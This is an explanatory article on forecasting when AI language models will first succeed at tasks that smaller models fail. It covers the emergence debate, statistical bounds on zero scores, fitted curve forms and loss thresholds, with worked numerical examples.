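# Predicting when AI models will first succeed at tasks that all earlier and smaller models fail

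## The problem of forecasting from scores of zero

Language models are programs that learn to predict text, and developers improve them largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. On many tasks, scores rise steadily as models grow. On others, every model up to some size fails completely, and then a larger one succeeds. Forecasting such a success means predicting, from the failures alone, which model will succeed first.

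The standard example is OpenAI's GPT-3. The company trained eight versions, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and the next largest with 13 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the seven smaller versions all scored 0.00% when asked to add two five-digit numbers with no worked examples in the prompt. The largest scored 0.65%, about one sum in 150, and 9.3% with worked examples in the prompt, as *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) records. Scores on three-digit addition rose more steeply. With examples in the prompt, the eight versions scored 0.15, 0.45, 0.30, 0.55, 0.75, 0.90, 8.4 and 80.4%, from smallest to largest. The first six scores would have given a forecaster little reason to expect the eighth.

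Developers want to predict such jumps because they must choose a model's design and training data before they can see what the finished model will do. Regulators want to predict them for two reasons. They need time to prepare for dangerous abilities, as *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out. A developer may also defend a release with an inability argument, the claim that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing at all.

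### Compute, loss and task scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) the model is trained on. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

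Most of that compute goes into pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict the next token. Pretraining loss is the model's average error at this task. The error on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token, so a model that was always certain and right would have the lowest possible loss, zero. Loss falls with scale along a very regular curve. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) notes that the curves for loss span more than seven orders of magnitude.

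Most people outside a laboratory care about downstream scores rather than loss. Downstream scores measure performance on actual tasks, such as doing sums, answering exam questions and writing programs that run. To find trends in these scores, researchers need models that differ in scale and little else. A developer can train a model ladder, a series of models built with the same recipe at increasing scale. Outsiders usually make do with a model family, the several sizes that one developer releases in one generation.

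Since a score cannot exceed 100%, forecasters often draw it as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near its ceiling. Extending the curve a little way is fairly safe when several models are on the steep part, but not when every model so far is on the flat part at the bottom.

### What a zero can mean

A test's floor is the lowest score it can show. For questions with free answers, the floor is zero. For multiple choice, it is the score expected from guessing, which is 25% with four options. A score at the floor sometimes means that the model cannot do the task. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Rewording the question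 won't help a network with fewer layers, because it cannot carry out the computation.

A model may also score zero because it succeeds too rarely for the test to detect. Its success rate, the probability that one attempt solves the task, can be above zero even when its score is zero. A model that solves one problem in ten thousand will nearly always score zero on a test of two hundred. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) reports real cases of this. It used additional two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to test the four GPT-3 models then on sale, and all four did better than chance, including models that had seemed completely unable to do the tasks. The success rates that a run of failures can rule out depend on the number of attempts, and a short test can't rule out low ones.

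The remaining possibility is poor elicitation. Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). It can change scores greatly. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got 15.4% of two-digit additions right with no example in the prompt, 73.0% with one example, and only 55.5% with many. On Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, several sizes of GPT-3 scored 0.00% without examples. Random guessing would score about 50% on this yes-or-no test, so ignorance cannot explain a zero. The most likely explanation is that the models never gave an answer in a form that the scoring accepted.

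Fine-tuning can lower the training compute at which models first succeed even further. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 began to add four- and five-digit numbers at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. They also report that fine-tuning Google's LaMDA models to write out their intermediate steps began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than three thousand times less. Part of the gap comes from teaching rather than elicitation, since fine-tuning on sums shows a model how to do them. But a tester who had only prompted the small models would have badly overestimated how far they were from succeeding.

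A model can score zero for different reasons, which lead to different forecasts but can't be distinguished from the score alone. If the model lacks the mechanisms the task requires, its past scores contain no trend to extrapolate. If it succeeds only rarely, forecasting is more promising, because the success rate may be rising even while measured scores stay at zero, and enough attempts would reveal it. If the elicitation was poor, a better prompt can raise the score without a new model.

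### Three questions about the next model

People who ask when a model will "get" a task may be asking whether the next model will score above the floor, where the onset lies (the point at which models first score measurably above it), or how fast scores rise afterwards. A formula from Snell and colleagues keeps the questions apart. They describe the score of a model with pretraining loss L as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

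Here B is the floor, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and A is the steepness of the rise. The next model will succeed if its loss is lower than E, but predicting the onset requires estimating E itself. While every model scores at the floor, B can be estimated from the data, but the data show only that E is below the lowest loss so far and contain no information about A.

A forecaster can correctly predict that a model will start to succeed at a task and still be badly wrong about how much its score will rise. Someone who predicted in 2020 that the largest GPT-3 would manage some five-digit additions without examples in the prompt would have been correct, but the model scored only 0.65%. On three-digit addition with examples, the 13-billion-parameter model was already succeeding sometimes, with a score of 8.4%, and the surprise was how steeply the score then rose with size. When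 the models had to restore words spelled backwards, also with examples, the two largest scored 0.42% and 0.44%, so a thirteenfold increase in size made almost no difference.

Asking only about the next model is the least demanding of the three, so it can make a forecaster look more skilled than they are. Anyone who answers "no" for each new model will be right every time until a model first succeeds. A high rate of correct answers is therefore weak evidence of skill unless it includes some correctly predicted first successes.

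The onset depends on the model as well as the task. On one arithmetic benchmark, Wei and colleagues found that scores first rose above the floor at 2 × 10²² FLOP for GPT-3 and at 10²³ FLOP for LaMDA, five times as much. They stress that better training data or a better recipe could make an ability appear with less compute. A statement such as "this task needs 10²³ FLOP" therefore applies to one way of building and prompting models, and becomes outdated as those methods improve.

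### The dispute over emergence

Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of such cases in 2022 and gave the definition that most later work has used. They call an ability emergent when small models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near random up to some scale and then rises well above random, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise.

Wei and colleagues' most instructive case is the Word in Context benchmark. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on it at any size, and neither did DeepMind's Chinchilla at about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design was at fault and suggested training a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3 but was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later scored above chance. The researchers had mistaken a lack of scale for a flaw in the architecture.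 Wei and colleagues also checked six emergent tasks for hidden progress and found that the models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores were still flat. They added that this did not let them predict at what scale the scores would start to rise.

Schaeffer and colleagues based their 2023 reply on that hidden progress, arguing that the jump in scores comes from all-or-nothing marking. If loss falls smoothly as models grow, the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. When an answer has k tokens and earns credit only if all of them are right, the model scores roughly pᵏ. This treats the tokens as independent, which the paper concedes they are not. With five tokens, raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 takes the score from 0.1% to 3%, a gain that is hard to see on a short test. Raising p from 0.75 to 0.95 takes the score from 24% to 77%.

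"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in performance came from the way answers were scored. It rescored GPT-3's arithmetic answers by how many symbols would have to change to correct each one, and the jumps gave way to gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, it found possible emergence under at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics. Despite its title, the paper expressly did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that the examples published by then might well be products of the analysis.

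*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, illustrates sudden success with a hidden score that rises with scale s as z = a log s + b, and a test that a model passes only when z exceeds a threshold τ. The result switches from fail to pass while the score rises smoothly. A forecaster who knows a, b and τ can solve for the onset exactly, at log s = (τ − b)/a, but one who has only failures learns only that the onset lies at a larger scale than those tested. The hidden score therefore helps forecasters only if they can measure it in weak models and say what level of it amounts to success.

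Later work suggests that the mirage argument explains some jumps but not others. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object to the substitute metric. A model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one symbol wrong but is off by 7,000, so partial credit for correct symbols may reward something other than arithmetic. Snell and colleagues make the more practical objection that the all-or-nothing result is the one of interest in many settings that matter for policy. For example, partial credit for a cyberattack that nearly works would be a poor measure of danger.

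Jumps also appear under smooth metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) followed models through training on two collections of exam questions, the English MMLU and the Chinese C-Eval. They measured accuracy, the probability given to the right option, and the Brier score, a squared-error measure of the same probabilities. All three stayed flat until pretraining loss fell below a threshold, and then improved. Snell and colleagues saw the same on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. However, Berti and colleagues review a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of models from a public leaderboard. Pooling so many differently built models would blur sharp onsets that occur at different sizes, so the result is better evidence about the whole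 population than about any one series of models of increasing size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

Whether a model succeeds at a task can depend on luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many small models that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary numbers from which training starts. On an addition task, the runs at many sizes split into two clusters, one that could handle longer sums and one that generalized poorly. By picking seeds, the researchers could produce a scaling curve that looked either abrupt or smooth. According to Berti and colleagues, the share of successful runs rises gradually with scale, even though each run tends to land in one cluster or the other.

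Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw this happen during training. They tested ten training runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, on the simple task of continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the right token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved checkpoint and the next, at a point that varied from run to run and came earlier on average in larger models. Because probability is a smooth metric, the scoring method cannot explain the jump. All ten runs learned the task at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some runs at the smaller sizes never did, so even a perfect forecast for the next run at those sizes could only have been a probability. These models are tiny and the task is easy, and nobody has trained a frontier model ten times to see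 whether its abilities vary in the same way.

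## What a curve fitted to near-zero scores can determine

A model that scores zero may still succeed occasionally, but the number of attempts limits how often. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Then n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which an unbroken run of failures would have had only a 5% chance:

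(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derived this bound for small drug trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect and doctors may be tempted to call the drug harmless. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. A hundred failures lower the bound to 3%, and a thousand lower it to 0.3%. Above about 30 attempts, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. To show that a model succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 failures and no successes.

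The usual error bar doesn't show how uncertain a score of zero is. Its width is proportional to √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed score and n is the sample size, so a score of 0 out of 10 and a score of 0 out of 10,000 both get an error bar of zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that such error bars usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on small, specialised benchmarks.

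If a model fails all ten attempts at each of ten problems, its average success rate on those problems, with the prompt and tools used in the test, is probably below 3%. These failures are much weaker evidence about an eleventh problem. Limited ability is even harder to detect on multiple-choice tests. On a hundred questions with four options each, guessing gives an average score of 25%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. A model that knew one answer in ten and guessed the rest would average 32.5%, less than two standard errors above chance.

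### Three models that all score zero

To forecast the next model, a forecaster has to connect the success rates of different models with a curve. The most common choice is the logistic sigmoid, which is a straight line once p is converted to logits, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)):

logit(p) = a + b log₁₀ C

Here C is training compute, a sets the height of the curve, and b is its slope, in logits per tenfold increase in compute. When the success rate p is small, its logit is almost equal to ln p, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies p by about eᵇ, which is 2.7 for a slope of 1 and nearly 150 for a slope of 5.

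Fitting the curve means finding the a and b that make the observed scores most probable. If every model fails every attempt, that probability is the product of (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ over the models, where model i has success rate pᵢ and makes nᵢ attempts. It approaches 1 without reaching it as the whole curve sinks towards zero, whatever the slope, so no best-fitting curve exists. A fitting program will usually return two numbers anyway, but they depend on where its search started, when it stopped, or what penalty it placed on extreme values. The scores show only that the curve is low at the sizes tested, which is possible with any upward slope if a is chosen to match.

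Suppose three models, trained with 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, each score 0 out of 100. The following three curves are all consistent with those scores.

| Curve | Slope | Success rate at 10²² | At 10²³ | Forecast for 10²⁴ | Chance of three zero scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.04% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 86% |
| B | 5 | 0.007% | 1% | 60% | 36% |
| C | 7.3 | 0.00007% | 0.1% | 60% | 90% |

Curve A predicts that the next model will fail almost as often as the last, and curve B predicts that it will solve most of the problems. The observed scores are 86/36, or about 2.4, times as likely under A as under B, which is weak evidence for A. A forecaster who initially thought the curves equally likely should still give B a 30% chance. Weighting the two predictions by these probabilities gives an expected score of 18% for the next model, which neither curve predicts.

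More attempts on the largest model could distinguish A from B, because B predicts ten successes in a thousand attempts and A predicts one. They would not help with A and C, which predict the same success rate at 10²³ FLOP. The three zeros favour C very slightly, since a steeper curve through the same point gives the smaller models less chance of a success.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a sigmoid fitted to near-zero scores as "close to unconstrained". One such sigmoid, fitted to the scores of two small Qwen2.5 models, missed the score of a larger one by 88 percentage points.

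### What the first successes add

Suppose instead that the largest model had solved 3 problems out of 100 and the others none. Curve B would then be more than 400 times as likely as curve A to produce the results. The 95% interval for the success rate at 10²³ FLOP would also exclude zero, running from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

The slope is still poorly determined. A curve through 3% with slope 1 gives the two smaller models success rates of 1.1% and 0.4%, and both would score zero about one time in five. With slope 5, both would score zero almost every time. The two zeros are therefore less than 5 times as likely under the steep curve as under the shallow one, but at 10²⁴ FLOP the shallow curve predicts 8% success and the steep one 82%.

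A second model above the floor helps more, because the forecaster can then estimate the slope from the data. If the scores were 0, 3 and 20 out of 100, the last two would give a slope of about 2.1 and a forecast of 67% for 10²⁴ FLOP, with a rough 95% range of 31% to 90%. That range is still wide, and it depends on the logistic form being right.

### The assumed form in the lower tail

Choosing a logistic curve means making an assumption about success rates too low for the test to measure. To see how much depends on this assumption, suppose two success rates were known exactly, 0.01% at 10²² FLOP and 1% at 10²³ FLOP. The curves below all pass through both points.

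| Assumed form | Implied rate at 10²¹ | Forecast for 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 in 1 million | about 50% |
| Ten logistic steps, all required | 1 in 8 million | 13% |
| exp(−cC^−α) | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| 2% easy items, the rest still out of reach | 1 in 2 million | 2% |
| Power law that may break after 10²³ | 1 in 1 million | 1% to 100% |

The exponential form has the strongest theoretical basis. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the scaling law for loss, assuming that the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power of model size N, that all tokens improve at the same rate, and that a large enough model would make no errors. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives a success rate p = exp(−cN^−α). When developers scale size and data together, the same form holds in compute with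 a different α. In the example, −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in compute, from 18.4 at 10²¹ FLOP to 9.2, 4.6 and finally 2.3 at 10²⁴. The success rate therefore grows ten-thousandfold, then a hundredfold, then tenfold. A logistic curve grows at an almost constant hundredfold until it nears the middle of its range, which is why the logistic forecast is five times as high.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of sudden jumps applies to steps as well as tokens, because a model completes a task of n steps, each with success rate p, with probability pⁿ. If all the steps are alike and p follows the exponential form, the product is exp(−ncN^−α), which is the same curve shifted towards larger models. With the numbers above, doubling the number of steps means that reaching any given score takes ten times as much compute. If the steps differ, Hu and colleagues prove that growth slows relative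 to the exponential form, because the hardest step eventually limits the overall success rate. Extending the early trend would then overestimate later scores.

Hu and colleagues' alternative explanation for sudden jumps has the opposite effect. A model may contain several mechanisms that can solve a problem, each improving at its own rate, and its success rate is that of the best mechanism at its size. Suppose one mechanism produces the 1% at 10²³ FLOP, while a second succeeds only 0.1% of the time but its −ln p falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP the second mechanism would succeed half the time, which nobody could have inferred from the first mechanism's trend. Hu and colleagues found curves that bent upwards in this way on five of eight tasks about unfamiliar patterns. They successfully fitted a two-mechanism curve to these results, though they call their test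 of the explanation superficial.

#### Easy and hard items

A benchmark score is an average over items, so it need not follow the curve of any single item. In the table's mixture, 2% of the items are easy, and the success rate on them rises from 0.5% to 50% between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. The benchmark score rises a hundredfold over that range, as in the other rows, but then levels off at 2% because there are no more easy items left to solve.

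*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that items within one benchmark differ in their thresholds, slopes and ceilings. It also shows that the average success rate exceeds the exponential of the negative average loss, by an amount that grows with the spread of losses. For instance, a model that solves one item half the time and another once in a million attempts has an average success rate of 25%, but a formula based on its average loss would give 0.07%.

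Xu and colleagues therefore sort items into groups of similar difficulty and fit a curve to each. They make no separate forecast for groups on which the small models show no usable growth, and estimate the full score from the groups that do have a trend. This works only if the small models score above the floor on some items and scores on the other items have a stable relation to those scores.

Success rates may commonly vary widely between problems on the same test. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that when Pythia models attempt 128 competition mathematics problems, a long tail of the problems have success rates close to zero. The first few successes on such a test give a forecaster information about its easiest problems, which may have little bearing on the rest.

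On tests where random guessing scores above zero, gains on some questions can also offset losses on others, so a flat score at chance level may hide both. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) divides the questions in six datasets by difficulty. As models grew, opposite trends on easy and hard questions roughly cancelled, and overall performance stayed flat until the easy questions began to improve again. This cannot happen when every question has a success rate of zero, because none can get worse.

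#### Structural breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, propose a more flexible formula, made of power-law segments joined by smooth bends. With one bend, or "break", it is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the score or error, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as compute or training data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment. The break is at d, c₁ is the change in slope there, and a small f makes the break sharp. When a curve starts flat because the models are guessing at random, c₀ is zero and a + b equals the chance score. Data from that flat stretch can determine only the sum a + b, so the location, size and sharpness of the break remain undetermined.

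When Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on held-out larger scales, it gave the most accurate extrapolation on 75% of the language tasks in an existing collection, compared with 10% for the next best formula. However, the points used for fitting usually included the region around a break, so the tests mostly measured how well the formula could extend a bend that had already begun.

Caballero and colleagues tested how early the forecast could be made by training a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, using different amounts of training data and averaging each point over more than a thousand runs. The curve broke at about 415 training examples, but their formula extrapolated accurately only when the fit included points at 720 examples or more. When they simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs, this minimum fell to 415, so the fit still needed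 data from around the break.

Caballero and colleagues conclude that no current method can extrapolate past a break that is sharp enough and far enough beyond the data. They add that data points well below such a break often do little to improve a forecast, even after larger models have passed it. Xu and colleagues similarly object to piecewise formulas because very large models often reach bends that the pieces fitted to small models do not contain.

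#### Why scores above the floor do not settle the form

Testing the forms on tasks that models can already do may not show which one to use for near-zero scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) compared the exponential form with a one-break version of Caballero's formula on twelve benchmarks. They fitted both to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points for the exponential form and 2.5 for the one-break form, and each was more accurate on six benchmarks. They fitted the exponential form only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy.

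*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) makes a similar choice for models that learn by trial and error. It fits a sigmoid and reports more stable results after leaving out the earliest, low-compute part of training. Both choices are sensible for predicting mid-range scores, but they remove the scores that someone forecasting a first success has to work with, and they leave the shape of the curve's lower tail untested.

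A forecaster also can't count on one type of curve fitting every task. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that a linear law relating loss to suitably transformed scores fitted closely in only 39% of the cases they reviewed. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely change the trend.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) show in *Sigmoids behaving badly* how misleading it can be to choose a family of curves with confidence. They simulated two epidemics, each in a population with two groups that differed in immunity and incubation period. The case counts matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply, so any forecast made from those days should have been the same for both. Fitting a standard sigmoid could have given a definite answer, but Sandberg and colleagues call the certainty of such fits spurious because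 it comes from the chosen family of curves.

### Outside information about the slope

If the scores cannot determine the slope, other evidence might. Suppose the largest model scores 0 out of 100, which puts its true success rate below 3%. On a logistic curve with a known slope of 1, the next model, with ten times the compute, would have a success rate below 8%. The limit would be 18% for a slope of 2 and 82% for a slope of 5. Even with a known slope, scores of zero cannot show that the next model will succeed, because the true curve may lie far below these limits.

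Easier versions of the same task can provide evidence about the slope. If models succeed on three-digit sums but not on five-digit ones, a forecaster can measure the slope on the three-digit sums and assume it is the same for the five-digit ones. Van Adrichem and colleagues make this assumption when they give models partial solutions as hints. Their formula uses the same slope in compute however much help a model gets, so the scores with hints determine the slope for the original task. They found the assumption more reasonable for some combinations of models and hints than for others.

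Loss on the correct answer can help too, since it varies even when every attempt fails. Hu and colleagues use easier problems to learn how this loss relates to the success rate, then apply the relation to problems with too few successes to fit. If the exponential form holds and the loss trend gives α, only c remains unknown. In the earlier example, where −ln p halves with each tenfold increase in compute, an upper bound of 3% on the largest model's success rate would imply an upper bound of 17% for a model with ten times the compute.

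The spread of difficulty among a benchmark's items also affects the shape of its curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place models and benchmarks on a common scale. Each benchmark has its own slope, which is steep when its items are nearly equal in difficulty and shallow when they vary widely.

Scores on other benchmarks can therefore show how far apart two models are in general ability even when both score zero on the new test, but they do not determine the new test's difficulty or slope. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where most models are on the flat part of the curve. Their estimates for these benchmarks are also much less certain.

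Borrowed information can also introduce errors. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1 and estimated that ceiling from five noisy points on the rising part. Over 500 trials, supplying the true growth rate moved the average estimate from 0.88 to 1.04, which is closer to the truth, but it also raised the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.19. A forecaster who takes a slope from another task doesn't have the true growth rate and has to guess how well the slope transfers.

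## Why task scores are less predictable than training loss

Training loss is easy to predict partly because it is an average over so much text. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and learning it reduces a model's loss on those tokens from 5 to almost 0. The model's overall loss would fall by only about 0.00005, too little to noticeably change the loss curve, but its score on a test of that skill would rise from the minimum to nearly full marks.

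Averaging can't fully explain why task scores are less predictable than training loss, because scores can change erratically even when a model's loss on the test's own answers falls steadily. Some of the unpredictability must arise between that loss and the score.

### From the probability of an answer to a mark

Schaeffer and colleagues looked for the point of failure in their 2024 study of multiple-choice tests. They gave twelve benchmarks to five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360), using models of different sizes and checkpoints saved during training. On such tests the model usually doesn't write anything. The testing software reads off how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the question, and turns these numbers into a mark in four steps:

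1. It takes the log-likelihood of the right answer, which is the model's loss on that answer with the sign reversed.
2. It converts the log-likelihood into a probability.
3. It divides this probability by the total probability of all the listed options, which gives the right answer's relative probability.
4. It gives the model 1 if the right answer is the most probable option and 0 otherwise.

For each question, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with training compute across a model family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step. The second step did not change rank correlations because it keeps the models in the same order. The third step reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and scoring by accuracy reduced it further. Using the Brier score instead of accuracy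 did not restore the correlation lost at the third step. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

The third step makes task scores harder to predict because it takes the wrong answers into account. The invented example below shows four models' results on one question with four options.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two together | Relative probability of right answer | Accuracy |
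|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25% | 0 |
| 10²² | 1% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 25% | 0 |
| 10²³ | 10% | 26% | 4% | 25% | 0 |
| 10²⁴ | 45% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 1 |

Over the first three models, the probability of the right answer rises a hundredfold, and its logarithm rises in a straight line. Accuracy stays at zero because the probability of the most likely wrong answer rises just as quickly. The fourth model gets the question right, with 45% on the right answer and 40% on that wrong answer, only because the wrong answer's probability has started to rise more slowly. If it had reached 46%, the model would still have scored zero.

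Real models show this pattern. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But among questions whose right answers have the same probability, the probability of the wrong answers can vary by several orders of magnitude. Du and colleagues cite similar evidence from an earlier study by Xia and colleagues, in which the losses on right and wrong options fell together during training and began to diverge only near the end.

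Such fluctuations don't cancel out over a whole benchmark. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 40% on every question. The model scores 100% if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong options, because each has only 20%, but it scores zero if a single wrong option has all 60%. The average probabilities of right and wrong answers are the same in both cases, so a forecaster needs to know how the probability of each wrong option will change on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that fitting such trends may be possible, but they leave the attempt to others and did not test any forecast on larger models held out of the analysis.

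Their correlations are also a poor guide to first successes. If only the largest of eight models answers a question correctly, the rank correlation between accuracy and compute is 0.58, so the question would count as poorly correlated even though no smaller model beats a larger one. If every model gets a question wrong, the correlation is undefined. This problem affects only the last step, from relative probability to accuracy, so it does not explain the fall from 90% to 40%.

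### Tasks with free answers

Competition from listed wrong answers cannot explain unpredictable scores on tasks where the model writes its own answer, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that their study covers only multiple choice. Yet scores on free-answer tasks also stay at their minimum and then rise. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, van Adrichem and colleagues found that the scores of the Delphi models, an open series of models of increasing scale, stayed at the minimum until about 10²² FLOP.

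Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested how far ahead such scores can be forecast. They had Pythia models make many attempts at 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems. They then predicted the largest model's success rate on GSM8K from models and checkpoints trained with less compute. Formulas based on compute gave reliable forecasts only when the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the largest model's compute.

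They also tried a formula based on the probability that a model gives to a worked reference solution. Its fitted constants hardly changed even when the fit used only models with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, so this probability is promising to measure in weak models. But the forecasts were no more accurate overall. The formula also requires first predicting the probability that the future model will give to the reference solutions.

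### How many tasks follow a trend

Explaining why one kind of score is hard to predict leaves open how common the problem is. The 39% that Lourie and colleagues reported in 2025 comes from 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used a year earlier to argue that scores scale reliably. The linear law fitted closely on 18 of them. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- Inverse: scores get worse as loss improves.
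- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction along the way.
- Noisy: scores improve, but with a great deal of scatter.
- Trendless: scores show no clear relation to loss.
- Breakthrough: scores follow a sigmoid.

The analysis starts from the loss each model actually reached on held-out text. Even someone who could predict a future model's loss perfectly would have had no simple rule for converting it into a score on most of the tasks.

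A task's category can depend on how the task is tested and which models are included. Lourie and colleagues compared results for ten of the tasks with those from a second project, by Magnusson and colleagues. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean trend in the second, which used different prompts and a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second project because that project's models covered too narrow a range of loss, but a wider range showed a trend. For the same reason, a forecaster whose models all still score at the floor can't tell a trendless task from one that is about to break through.

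The text used to measure loss also matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the web corpus C4 looked better or worse than models trained on another corpus, RedPajama, depending on whether the researchers measured loss on C4 or on computer code.

#### The objection that the models were small

These results come from small models and may not hold for larger ones. The models in the second project had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, and models of that size score close to chance on many tasks. Krajewski and colleagues used models with up to 17 billion parameters and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Across 130 training runs, the exponential form described scores on all twelve of their benchmarks well. It also worked on benchmarks that require free answers, although one of these, GSM8K, had the largest forecasting error of the twelve,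 at 5.6 percentage points.

Krajewski and colleagues' optimism applies only to models that already score above chance. They report that extrapolation becomes reliable only above some amount of compute, which differs from task to task, and that fits below that amount can be brittle. The training data also matter. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores on mathematics and programming stayed at chance level, while scores on several general tests still followed the curve.

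*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why small models can mislead. The result of a training run depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the combinations of settings they tried came within a small margin of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. They could see no scaling law for loss after trying four combinations at each size, but could fit an accurate one after trying 256. Some of the irregularity in studies of small models may therefore come from poor settings. However, this experiment concerned loss rather than task scores. The paper still cites the 39% figure and says that better metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it.

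The 39% figure describes one particular collection of tasks, models and prompts. The share would probably be higher with larger, better-tuned models. But this does little to help forecast a first success, because any model that scores at the floor on a task is too small for that task, however large it is.

### Thresholds in loss

Loss might show where a flat task score begins to rise. Du and colleagues tested this by training more than 30 models with the same architecture, the same tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) and the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and the researchers tested them repeatedly during training. The other 28 were smaller or trained for less time.

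On twelve datasets, models with the same pretraining loss had about the same scores, regardless of size or length of training. Compute predicted scores less well, since on most tasks models of different sizes scored differently with the same compute. Scores on eight of the datasets improved from the beginning. On the other four, no model did better than guessing until its loss had dropped to about 2.2. Two of these, MMLU and C-Eval, are multiple-choice tests, but GSM8K and its Chinese translation ask for free answers, so competition between listed options cannot be the only cause of the delay.

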